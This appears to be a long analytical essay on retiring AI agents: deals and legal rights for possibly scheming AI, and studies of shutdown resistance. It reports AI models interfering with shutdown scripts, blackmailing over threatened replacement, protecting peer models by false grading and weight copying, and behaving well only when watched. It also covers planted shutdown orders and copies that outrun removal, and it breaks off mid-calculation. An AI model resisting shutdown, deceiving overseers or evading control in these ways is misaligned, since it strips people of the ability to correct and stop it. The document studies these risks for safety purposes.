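Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. It was the company's first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model said in its interview that it was "at peace" with retirement. When asked what it wanted, it expressed interest in sharing its reflections outside the usual question-and-answer format. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed.

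The resulting newsletter, Claude's Corner, was to carry weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review each essay and post it by hand. They do not edit the essays and say they would veto one only for a strong reason. Anthropic also kept Opus 3 available to paying users of its chat service, and to others on request. It has not promised the same for other models, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models kept available.

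This is weak evidence that terms reduce resistance. Opus 3 seems to have accepted retirement already, and it had no servers or money of its own to resist with. Anthropic chose it partly because users and staff were fond of it, so an unpopular model might be offered much less. As Anthropic acknowledges, a model's answers also depend on the context of the interview and on how much the model trusts the company. An interviewer could at least check whether an answer is stable by asking the same question in several ways.

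Other developers seem to have promised less. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi wrote in November 2025 that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. Companies routinely retire models. For example, Salib and Goldstein cite a January 2026 notice that OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT. A company that retires a model may still keep the weights, but without a public promise, neither users nor the model can count on it.

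### Stored weights

Keeping the weights makes retirement reversible. If the successor fails, the operator can bring back the old model, and researchers can study it in the meantime. If people later decide they wronged the model, they can still do something about it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

To preserve an agent, the operator would also have to store its memory, but should not store working credentials with it. Anyone who restarted the agent would then get its knowledge without gaining access to the systems it had used.

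A company that archives its retired models also has to guard them for decades, and the archive grows with every retirement. A thief could run a model without the monitoring and account checks that surrounded it in service. Anthropic's commitments do not cover how it will protect the weights, or what will happen to them if the company closes. If it went bankrupt, the weights might be among its most valuable assets, and creditors would want to sell them.

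Sensible precautions would include encrypting the weights and storing them offline, splitting the key among several people, and recording every access. The agent that runs the company's servers should not administer the archive, since it could then restart its predecessors or a copy of itself. An operator should also not promise unconditional preservation, because a court or regulator may order a model deleted, as the US Federal Trade Commission has done.

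### Why each side might strike first

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, want much more than archives and interviews. They would give capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. Their argument starts from a game between humans and an AI whose goals differ from theirs. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. Attacks by humans include switching the AI off or retraining it, so an ordinary retirement counts as an attack. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first.

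| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking back and nothing otherwise. The AI therefore does better by attacking in either case, and so do the humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

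The order assumes that a successful attacker gains resources the other side would have used, that fighting destroys some of those resources, and that attacking is better than having to defend. It also assumes that each side has a reason to make its attack decisive, because an opponent that survives may strike back.

Under current law, the company that built an AI owns it and can delete it at will. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is much less valuable to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the owner will want to replace it. The owner gets most of the benefit of replacing it, but everyone bears the risk that the AI retaliates. Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off.

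The game is about AI systems of "moderate power", which have some chance of escaping human control but would risk a lot by trying. Salib and Goldstein consider today's systems too weak for the game to apply. Their argument therefore doesn't show that a company must bargain with an AI system that processes its invoices, though it may apply sooner to agents that have their own money and can move between servers.

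### Why a right to stay on is not enough

A simple legal remedy would be to forbid people to shut the AI down without good reason. Salib and Goldstein model this as a transfer from humans to the AI. Humans still make the AI work for them, but have to treat it better, and the AI either obeys or attacks. Let A be what humans would gain by attacking an AI that does not fight back, and t the part of it that they give up. The arrangement is stable if

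t > 1,000 and A − t > 3,000

The first condition makes obeying better for the AI than fighting, and the second makes the arrangement better for humans than ignoring the AI. Together they require A to be more than 4,000. A transfer of 1,500 meets both conditions when A is 5,000, but no transfer does when A is 3,999, even though the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

The right is also hard to trust, because humans lose whatever the AI gains from it and may later repeal it. If people expect the AI to become more powerful, they have a further reason to attack it while they can still win.

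### How contracts change the payoffs

Contracts can make both sides better off. An AI might design a vaccine in return for compute to use for its own goals, with each side valuing what it gets more than what it gives up. Without enforceable contracts, whichever side receives its part first does best by giving nothing in return. A court that awards damages removes that incentive.

No court could enforce a contract not to attack, since a successful attack might leave no court to sue in. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on a long series of small exchanges, which gives both sides a reason not to attack because an attack would end the trade. In their example, each side gains 3 from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

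There is evidence that trade can reduce conflict among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But people on both sides of those conflicts had many other reasons to want peace, and an AI might have none.

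Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. An AI that is better than people at everything might still hire them to maintain its servers if its scarcest resource is computer chips, which people do not need to survive. If its scarcest resource is energy, which people do need, it may prefer to seize the power stations rather than trade.

Even if both sides would gain from trade, war remains possible. If either side expects an attack, its best response is to attack too. Salib and Goldstein see legal rights partly as a signal that humans intend to trade. They would grant the rights early, while humans could still dominate the AI, because the signal is more convincing when humans give something up to send it.

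This argument fits retirement poorly because, as Salib and Goldstein note in passing, cooperation emerges only if nobody has fixed the number of exchanges in advance. An AI that expects 100 more exchanges before it retires would earn 300 from them, far less than 5,000. If each exchange has some constant chance of being the last, the expected total exceeds 5,000 only when that chance is below 0.06%.

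The AI would keep the incentive only if it still had something to gain after retirement. It could own a fund that continues to support its goals, or run occasionally for people who want to use it. Opus 3's continued availability is a small example, although Anthropic controls it entirely.

### Deals with systems that may be scheming

In June 2025, Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposed bargaining with AI systems without waiting for new laws. A schemer is an AI that hides its own goals and quietly undermines its developers' safety work. By Redwood's definition, an early schemer has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. It can also expect a more capable model to replace it.

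A system facing retirement could try to influence its successor, but the successor may have different goals. It could help the successor seize power and hope for a reward, but it can't reach an agreement with a system that doesn't exist yet. It can reach one with humans now, so they can offer something more definite.

Under the proposed deal, developers donate money to a foundation, earmarked for the AI's interests. In return, the AI reveals how it is misaligned, stops sabotaging safety research, reports security flaws it knows about and does not try to take over the company. The AI can spend some of the money once the developers have partly verified its cooperation. The rest stays invested until people have better tools for judging whether it kept its side of the deal.

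This suits a retiring agent fairly well, since it has information to offer and little future to protect. Salib told Transformer that an AI that confesses invites its developers to modify it or withhold it from use, which ends its chance to do whatever it cared about. That may make confessing a bad deal for the AI, but an agent that is retiring anyway has less to lose.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, tested an offer of this kind on Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic later retired. They wanted to see whether the model would stop lying to them if it could openly object to tasks it disliked. Some offers included a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice. Transformer reports that the model took the deal more than 75% of the time and that the researchers donated $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer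 to take its objection directly to Fish.

This suggests that having someone to complain to may matter more than payment, at least for this model. That would be convenient, because listening takes few resources. But the model was objecting to tasks, not facing removal. A closer test would offer retirement terms in half the runs of a shutdown scenario and compare how often the model resists with and without them.

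### Promises to a system with no standing in court

An AI system can't sue an operator who breaks a promise, and after a shutdown it can't find out whether the promise was kept. It also has reason to doubt that the offer is real. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans control much of what an AI sees and remembers. Developers often test models with invented scenarios, so a generous retirement offer may look like another test.

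Redwood Research would have the foundation's trustees represent the AI, so the AI would have to place more trust in them than in its developer. Redwood admits that the law is not designed for this and that much would depend on choosing trustees who care about the job. Pan thinks legal rights for AI would make deals easier to enforce but are not strictly necessary.

Another answer is to make fewer promises about the distant future. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends favouring deals that people can verifiably complete soon. For a retirement, the operator could make a donation or publish the system's statement before the shutdown date, and let the system check that this was done. The system might take an advance payment and still resist, so the operator could leave part of the money with the trustees until the shutdown is complete.

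Developers could also mark genuine offers. Lukas Finnveden of Redwood and two collaborators suggest using a credible "honest" tag for real situations and compensating models deceived in safety tests. Developers could still run deceptive tests without the tag, but using it falsely even once could make every later offer less believable.

It is also unclear whom a deal binds. An agreement with one instance may have no effect on another that has no record of it. Redwood Research suggests adding a summary of the deal to later prompts or, preferably, training the model on documents about it. If an agent has many copies, the operator could withhold payment until all of them have stopped, which would give each copy a reason to help find the others.

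### Paying for threats

If an operator gives better terms to systems that seem likely to resist, it rewards them for seeming dangerous. Paying for confessions creates a similar problem. Transformer describes a hypothetical offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, which might give a model a reason to scheme, keep the evidence and sell it later.

It is probably best to offer the same retirement terms to every system of a given kind, announce them long before any system retires, and withdraw them from any system that resists. A system then gains nothing by making threats, and nobody has to guess which systems are dangerous.

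Uniform terms give a system no reason to confess, because it gets them either way. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying an AI something for admitting that it is misaligned and more for convincing evidence. The reader adds that accepting a deal is itself a sign of scheming. But a harmless model may accept because it tends to agree to things, so Redwood Research leans toward paying only systems that really are scheming and can help. To discourage a model from scheming to earn the payment, developers could pay less for a confession than the scheme was worth to the model, although they would have to guess that value.

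### Money as a means to resist

An agent can spend money on servers, copies of itself and people to help it. Terms that make retirement more attractive by offering money could therefore also make resistance more likely to succeed.

Salib and Goldstein reply that property makes matters worse only if an AI of moderate power can use it to become so powerful that it no longer fears humans or needs to trade with them. They would attach duties to the rights. An AI would not be allowed to improve its own abilities without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence, and it might have to report how it uses its compute. They would not give it a right to privacy or to copy itself. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, even if it had not hurt anyone yet.

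They also argue that conflict with such an AI is practically certain unless it has rights, so granting them can at worst delay the conflict, although a later one might be more destructive. This follows from their game, but a reader who thinks humans can keep custody of the compute will not accept the premise. They add that people would quickly withdraw the rights if an AI did something frightening. That may reassure humans, but it makes the rights less valuable to an AI deciding whether to rely on them.

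Trustees can hold a retiring agent's money and release it only after the last instance has stopped, so that the agent can't use it to pay for resistance. The trustees would also need limits on what they can buy. Redwood's list of possible uses for the money includes running copies of the AI in a data centre, which could undo the retirement. An operator might allow this only on machines that humans can turn off.

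### Systems that want a great deal

Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and values each additional one equally. A donation of a few million dollars would matter far less to it than even a small chance of controlling the world's factories. Redwood Research accepts that a powerful AI of this kind would ignore modest offers, and that people might have to offer it a substantial fraction of control over the future.

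An early system has a much lower chance of success, so it should accept less. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of seizing everything, resistance is worth a millionth of everything. An offer of one part in 100,000 is worth five times as much if the system thinks it has a 50% chance of receiving it. If the system had a 1% chance of success and trusted the offer equally, the offer would have to exceed 2% of everything. A single company could hardly promise even the smaller share, so such offers would probably need government backing.

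Many systems may be easier to satisfy. Redwood Research gives the examples of an AI that wants modest personal well-being, one that cares about a cause such as animal welfare, and one that likes paperclips but doesn't care much more about a trillion than a billion. An operator can't be sure which kind it has, but it can make a modest offer to any of them. The operator should make the offer early, because a system that already has a good chance of taking what it wants has little reason to accept.

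## Whether current systems resist shutdown and replacement

If an agent reliably stops when its operator tells it to, the operator has less need to control the agent's compute, use outside reviewers or set retirement terms. These views therefore differ first on whether current agents do this. In most experiments, most models obey a shutdown order, but the rate of resistance ranges from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model and scenario. None of the experiments involved an agent that really owned its compute.

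### Shutdown orders during ordinary work

*ShutdownMod*, co-written by Thornley, tests what agents do when a shutdown order interrupts an ordinary job. Each test cuts off a recording of an agent at work, inserts an order to stop and asks a model to continue from there. The recordings come from three collections: SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix software bugs; Terminal-Bench 2, in which they do jobs through a command line; and SWE-chat, which records real developers working with a coding agent. Using 50 tasks from each collection, ten cutting points, six versions of the order and seven models gave 63,000 tests.

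One of the six orders to stop was a plain request, and the others mentioned an emergency halt by a human overseer, a production failure that needed the resources, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, or a nearly exhausted budget. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check that the order was genuine. The researchers counted it as non-compliant if it postponed, refused or carried on with its task.

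| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

These rates are low, but they exclude replies that neither stopped nor continued the work, many of which may have been malformed. On Terminal-Bench, such replies made up another 6.0%, so agents registered a valid stop only 90.3% of the time. If a company sent a stop order to 500 agents that behaved like this, the operator would have to deal with about 18 that resisted and another 30 that gave no usable answer.

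A company that watches only for open refusals would miss much of the resistance. Models openly postponed or refused in 17% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench. In most of the others, they kept issuing commands. On SWE-chat, however, about 70% of the non-compliant replies were open postponements or refusals.

The rates also vary a lot with the order's wording. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 27% of the orders that mentioned a production failure but only 2% of those that mentioned a cancelled task. A drill that always uses the same order could therefore make an agent look much more obedient than it is.

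### Genuine and planted orders

An agent often reads files, emails and web pages that other people wrote, and some of these may contain prompt injections, which are pieces of text made to look like instructions. Developers want agents to ignore such text, but a genuine shutdown order may look just like it.

In the main tests of *ShutdownMod*, agents could tell whether an order was genuine by checking a digital signature. The operator's side signs each order with a secret key, and the agent knows beforehand which key to expect. If the agent asks for a check, a program outside its control verifies the signature and reports the result. The signature also covers the task and the time of the order, which makes it harder to reuse an old order for another task.

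The researchers had earlier run the six orders without a signature or any way to check them, collecting about 300 replies per model on each benchmark. They counted replies with no decision as non-compliant in these runs but not in the main ones. For a fairer comparison, the table below counts every reply on Terminal-Bench that did not register a stop. The last column covers a separate test in which the researchers planted the overseer's order in data the agent was reading, so the agent was wrong to stop.

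| Model | No stop, check available | No stop, no check available | Stopped on a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

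Six of the seven models stopped more often when they could check the order. Across all seven, models failed to stop about 17% of the time without the check and 10% with it. DeepSeek stopped less often with the check, mainly because 20% of its replies contained no decision. It may have had trouble following the more complicated procedure.

When the models had no way to check who sent an order, those that most readily obeyed genuine orders were also the easiest to fool. Anyone who could get Gemini to read a file could probably have stopped it. Qwen ignored every planted order, but it also failed to stop for nearly half of the genuine ones. Training an agent to be more obedient without giving it a way to recognise its operator may therefore make it easier for strangers to shut down.

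Any procedure that relies on the agent's cooperation should therefore include authentication. This matters most for an agent that rents its own servers, since its operator may have no quicker way to stop it. Some of the preparation has to happen before an emergency:

- The agent needs to know which key to trust, and somebody has to update this if the company is sold or the key is stolen.
- The secret key and the program that checks signatures should be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that administers both could approve or reject any order it liked.
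- The agent needs a rule for orders it can't verify. Pausing and asking the operator is usually sensible, but an attacker could then interrupt it repeatedly.

Signatures may not solve the whole problem. The results don't show whether agents would reject an order that failed the check, because the planted orders were part of the runs without a check, and every completed check in the main benchmark runs confirmed the order was genuine. Some agents verified an order and still didn't stop. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant replies came after a successful check. In one SWE-bench test, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then asked for a delay because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it.

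### Agents that can reach the off switch

In those tests, a model could only reply to the order. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave its agents access to the shutdown mechanism. The agents solved a series of maths problems, and partway through they learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the agent interfered with the mechanism.

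*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that in the first results, from 2025, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without instructions to comply, and in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow it. Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time under the same conditions.

Critics blamed ambiguous instructions and poor training incentives for the resistance, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Palisade then tried to remove the ambiguity by telling models that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Most complied, but Grok 4 and o3 still resisted, according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*.

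News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* gives Grok 4's rate of shutdown resistance as 92.6% at first, 72% with an explicit instruction to comply, and 97% when that instruction was in the system prompt. The last figure is particularly odd because models are supposed to give more weight to the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions. These figures are second-hand, but BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited* also notes that models in Palisade's paper resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

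In a partial replication from BlueDot Impact, o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000. The uncertainty ranges overlap (8–22% and 21–26%), so the results are consistent. One replication on one model provides little evidence about Grok 4, but it makes it unlikely that the effect occurred only in Palisade's runs.

A more recent assessment by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, found on 25 November 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a current model, had interfered with its shutdown in 40% of relevant cases when it ran without added guardrails. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment. Concordia says the two sides fixed its fee beforehand, regardless of the results, and that DeepSeek had no say over the conclusions. A company also has little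 reason to pay for a result this embarrassing, so bias in DeepSeek's favour is not much of a concern.

The same model failed to comply in only 1.7% to 8.5% of the ShutdownMod tests. The model version, instructions and scoring may all differ, so the gap can't be attributed to a single cause. But an agent that answers a shutdown order politely could plausibly still interfere with a shutdown mechanism it can access. An operator should therefore test both how the agent responds to an order and whether it interferes with the mechanism, because good behaviour in a conversation doesn't prove that the mechanism is safe from the agent.

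### Threatened replacement

The best-known tests of replacement are from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, which gave 16 models the role of an assistant at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the assistant learned from the company's emails that it would soon be replaced and that the person responsible was having an affair. Five leading models, each from a different company, threatened to reveal the affair in 79% to 96% of runs, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

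Lynch and colleagues designed the scenario to leave few other options. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, objects that a harmful act was the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so the test may have measured problem-solving more than self-preservation. Some models also reasoned about what would be good for the company instead of what would happen to them. However, Lynch and colleagues thought their artificial setting might make them underestimate how common the behaviour would be in practice.

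Models also misbehaved when nobody threatened them. In another of Anthropic's scenarios, an AI system had a goal such as promoting American industry, its company then adopted a conflicting strategy, and a competitor asked for confidential plans. LawAI notes that the system faced neither shutdown nor replacement, so any disclosure could only have served its assigned goal.

Google DeepMind research published in March 2026 makes the high blackmail rates less worrying for ordinary use. According to Kahn's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), the researchers traced most such behaviour to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. They found that the risk fell almost to zero without this language, and that companies' real prompts almost never contain it. An operator could therefore avoid much of the problem by not telling an agent that its goal matters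 above all else.

Newer models usually stop when asked. ShutdownMod gave 19 models a plain, unsigned order to stop on 50 SWE-bench tasks. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped every time, and 15 of the 19 models failed to stop in at most 10% of cases. But Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed in 44%, and a small Qwen model in 78%, so a newer model is not always more obedient, even from the same company. A model with no failures in 50 tests could still have a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

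These were requests to stop a job, so they don't show how the same models would react to being replaced by a successor. A model may find replacement harder to accept if it has reason to think that the successor will pursue a different goal, or easier because the successor will finish the work. Researchers need to test current models with the same order to stop, varying only whether the model will have no successor, a similar one or one with opposing goals.

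### Agents that protect other agents

An operator may also assign one agent to supervise or shut down others. Yujin Potter and colleagues at two University of California campuses tested whether the supervising agent would do this job. Kahn reports that they used seven models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each was given a role at a fictional company, either grading another model or managing the files containing that model's weights. If it did the job properly, the other model would be shut down.

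Potter and colleagues counted four kinds of misconduct by the supervisor model: grading falsely, interfering with the shutdown mechanism, preserving weights without permission, and pretending to comply while people were watching. Nobody asked the supervisor to protect the other model, and the prompts did not stress the importance of its task. All seven models tested as supervisors still protected their peers to a significant extent. Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the other model's shutdown in 99.7% of runs when the two had worked well together before. Gemini 3 Pro preserved the other model's weights in up to 97% of runs.

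Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, called them unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. This is still resistance because it delays an authorised shutdown, but an operator can see the refusal and reassign the task.

Some models also treated their own shutdown differently when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in 31% of runs when it knew about a peer, but in only 1% when it did not. This gives developers another reason to test agents together.

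In September 2026, Amelie Knecht and colleagues published a larger comparison, covering 17 models. Agents in groups interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), the agents had no job to finish and were only supposed to explore their environment. This was meant to rule out the possibility that they were protecting unfinished work.

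Several changes affected the rate:

| Change | Effect on interference |
|---|---|
| More agents take part | Rises |
| The shutdown seems more final | Rises |
| Instructions forbid interference | Falls, but not to zero |
| The agent facing shutdown is a stranger | Falls |
| The environment presents shutdown as routine | Falls considerably |
| The agents have an unrelated task | Falls almost to zero |
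| The task itself triggers the shutdown | Rises again |

Interference nearly disappeared when agents had something else to do, which is encouraging because agents at work usually do. But an agent that administers a cluster will sometimes have to shut down other agents as part of its task. An operator could reduce the risk by giving this job to a simple program. According to Financial Express, the study took place in controlled environments and doesn't show that today's systems would resist a real shutdown.

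Potter's group repeated the weight-preservation test under somewhat more realistic conditions, with software that companies use to run agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro still often preserved the other model's weights. The company and the threatened model were presumably still fictional.

### Five explanations

Resistance can have several causes, and the right remedy depends on the cause. The reasons a model gives are weak evidence of why it resisted. In ShutdownMod, more than half of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench gave no reason, and a model can give a reason that did not cause its behaviour.

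*Pursuit of the task.* An agent might resist shutdown because it can't finish its task once it stops, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. In ShutdownMod, models said the task came first in 12% to 26% of non-compliant replies, depending on the setting, and said they were nearly finished in another 5% to 14%. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end, when less work remained. Orders that mentioned a cancelled task, which leaves little to finish, had the lowest non-compliance rate in all three settings of the main tests.

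This explanation fits the experiments on single agents well but fits Knecht's results poorly, since her agents had no task to finish and behaved better when given one. Potter's supervisors also failed at their assigned job in order to protect a peer. Pursuing a task may therefore explain much of the delay when an agent is working, but something else must explain why agents protect each other.

*Doubt about authority.* On Terminal-Bench, models called the order suspicious in 39% of non-compliant replies, more often than they gave any other reason. Most of these replies came from Qwen. Qwen failed to comply 1.8% of the time when it checked the signature and 28.7% of the time when it didn't check. But Qwen decided whether to check, and it may have checked more often when it was already inclined to stop. Doubt also can't explain why an agent continues after a successful check, unless the agent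 distrusts the check too.

An agent told to finish every problem and also to allow a shutdown has ambiguous instructions, and has to guess which matters more. The fall in o3's rate from 79 to 7 runs in 100 suggests that this ambiguity was a large part of the problem. Wording mattered in ShutdownMod too. Without a signature, Fable 5 failed to stop after 70% of the budget warnings on Terminal-Bench, but after only 4% of the overseer's orders. Kimi took one budget warning as a reason to apply its fix quickly.

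However, clearer instructions don't always work. Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite* summarises an essay by the psychologist Peter J. Marshall, who compares two experiments. In one, resistance disappeared once the researchers said that allowing shutdown had priority. In a much larger one, some resistance remained, and Marshall considers the reason an open question.

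*Imitation.* Language models learn from human writing, including stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. A dramatic scenario might lead a model to continue the story as those stories usually go, by resisting. This explanation fits Knecht's finding that agents interfere less when shutdown looks routine and Palisade's finding that models resisted more when told "you will never run again".

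Experiments confirm that training on text can produce such behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on answers that argued against shutdown or replacement because of what would be lost, such as working relationships and unfinished work. In 36 new scenarios, another model questioned the trained one for up to eight turns, and a judge scored the conversation for self-preservation. Models scored highest when their training answers gave the most explicit first-person reasons for continuing.

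The training text need not mention shutdown so directly. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for ordinary-looking training data that changes a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. They produced 6,575 small datasets that each induce one of eight behaviours, including resistance to shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who tried to predict a dataset's side effect were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer could therefore make a model more resistant by accident. But these experiments show only that training can have this effect, not that it caused any commercial model's resistance.

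Finally, a model might value its own continued operation, regardless of its task. The "never run again" result and the threats in the replacement scenario also fit this explanation. But a system can keep itself running without valuing its operation. Marshall gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when the battery is low because its designers built it to. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) also warns that a model's preference for "keep" over "stop" in a test doesn't demonstrate any motive.

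It is also unclear what a model would be trying to preserve. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers trained versions of five models to identify with one attribute, such as their weights, goal or model family. The training data contained no preferences or intentions. In 72 of 75 comparisons, the models became more protective of the attribute they identified with. They generally became less protective of the others, so the training redirected their resistance to change without increasing it overall. This suggests that developers could influence a model's attachment to its weights or its current instance.

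The evidence for a general drive to persist seems weaker than the evidence for the other explanations. If current models had a strong drive to persist, they would probably resist interruptions to ordinary work more than 1.4% of the time. Such a drive may still play a part in some models, particularly when there is no task and the instructions are clear. The cause matters to operators because the remedies differ. Signatures help when a model doubts that an order is genuine, clear priorities help when instructions are ambiguous, and a proper handover helps when work is unfinished, but an offer of more running time would appeal mainly to a system that values running.

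### Evidence that would separate them

Researchers could distinguish these causes by changing one feature of a scenario and leaving the rest alone.

| Change | Explanation it supports if resistance falls sharply |
|---|---|
| The work is complete, or somebody else will finish it | Pursuit of the task |
| The agent sees proof that the order is genuine | Doubt about authority |
| The instructions say which goal has priority | Ambiguous instructions |
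| The same facts appear in dull, technical language | Imitation |
| The decision concerns another program in the same position | A drive to persist |

Researchers can make the last change by asking a model to choose between an existing program and a better replacement, first as the existing program and then as the replacement. A model that judges only by quality should pick the same program both times. If it favours whichever program it is assigned to be, quality can't explain the difference.

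Small studies would struggle to detect such effects in models that rarely resist. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a resistance rate of 1% from one of 2%, researchers need about 2,300 runs of each version. A hundred runs are enough for a model that resists often, such as Grok 4.

A drive to persist would be the best explanation if a model resisted shutdown even when its work was complete, the order was verified, the priorities were clear and the wording was neutral. The evidence would be stronger if the model also sacrificed other goals to keep running, and did so in many unrelated settings.

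### Models that recognise a test

If a model recognises a test and behaves well in order to look safe, the test will understate its resistance. The test may overstate that resistance if the model treats an obviously invented crisis as a story or a puzzle. Potter's models sometimes behaved properly only when they thought people were watching, which is a reason to take the risk of understatement seriously.

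Two other models judged how likely each ShutdownMod transcript was to come from a test, on a scale from 0 (certainly real) to 1 (certainly a test). Transcripts from SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench averaged 0.95 and 0.98. Those from SWE-chat averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 they gave a separate set of real transcripts. Non-compliance on SWE-chat was still only 1.4%, so the low rates don't seem to depend on scenarios that are easy to recognise as tests.

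However, the shutdown order can reveal that the scenario is a test. SWE-chat transcripts averaged just 0.43 before the order arrived. The scores also come from outside judges, so they can't establish what the tested model noticed or whether it acted on it. Unannounced stand-down drills on working agents would provide better evidence.

### Agents with something to lose

The agents in ShutdownMod had no servers or money at stake. The researchers blocked the agents' commands and recorded only what they tried to do. An agent that had persuaded its operator never to send an order would have counted as fully compliant. The tests also covered only goals that the agents received in their instructions, so they provide little evidence about agents that acquired other goals in training.

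*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control* reviewed two self-preservation studies, including *Agentic Misalignment*, and found the same gap in both. The studies tested how models react to an immediate crisis, but not whether a model would quietly gather resources or hide its abilities long before anyone tried to remove it. This slower resistance may matter more than a refusal when an agent controls its own compute, because an agent that has spent months adding servers and reserves could obey every small order and still be very hard to remove.

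A closer test would give some agents real but limited control of compute. Researchers could put one group on an account the operator can cancel, let a second group pay for servers from its own wallet, and give a third group no control at all. After several weeks of ordinary work, they would order every agent to stop. They would count how many ended all their instances, stopped their payments and handed over their remaining funds. They would also compare the servers each agent had acquired before the order with what its job required.

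A test of whether agents resist shutdown when they control their own compute needs an outer boundary that the agents can't cross, with people outside it who can turn everything off. This makes the test safe to run, but it also means that the agents never fully own their compute, and a capable agent may notice this.

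## Whether a shutdown order stops every copy

A shutdown order stops only the copies it reaches, so an agent can obey every order it receives and still be running somewhere. A company might send the order to the ten copies on its list while an eleventh, which an engineer started on a test server, keeps running. The problem gets much worse if copies can start new copies. Experiments on shutdown resistance can't detect missed copies, because they test how a copy responds to an order it has received.

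### Copying against removal

A lineage of copies can persist if its members start new copies faster than existing ones stop. Suppose each copy starts three others a week on average while it runs, and runs for half a week on average, which is a stopping rate of two per week. The cause can be a shutdown, a lack of money or a host failure, and it makes no difference to the calculation. A running copy then has a 3/5 probability of starting another copy before it stops and a 2/5 probability of stopping first.

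Let q be the probability that a lineage with one copy eventually dies out. If that copy stops first, the lineage is over. If it copies itself first, there are two lineages, and both have to die out:

q = 2/5 + (3/5) × q²

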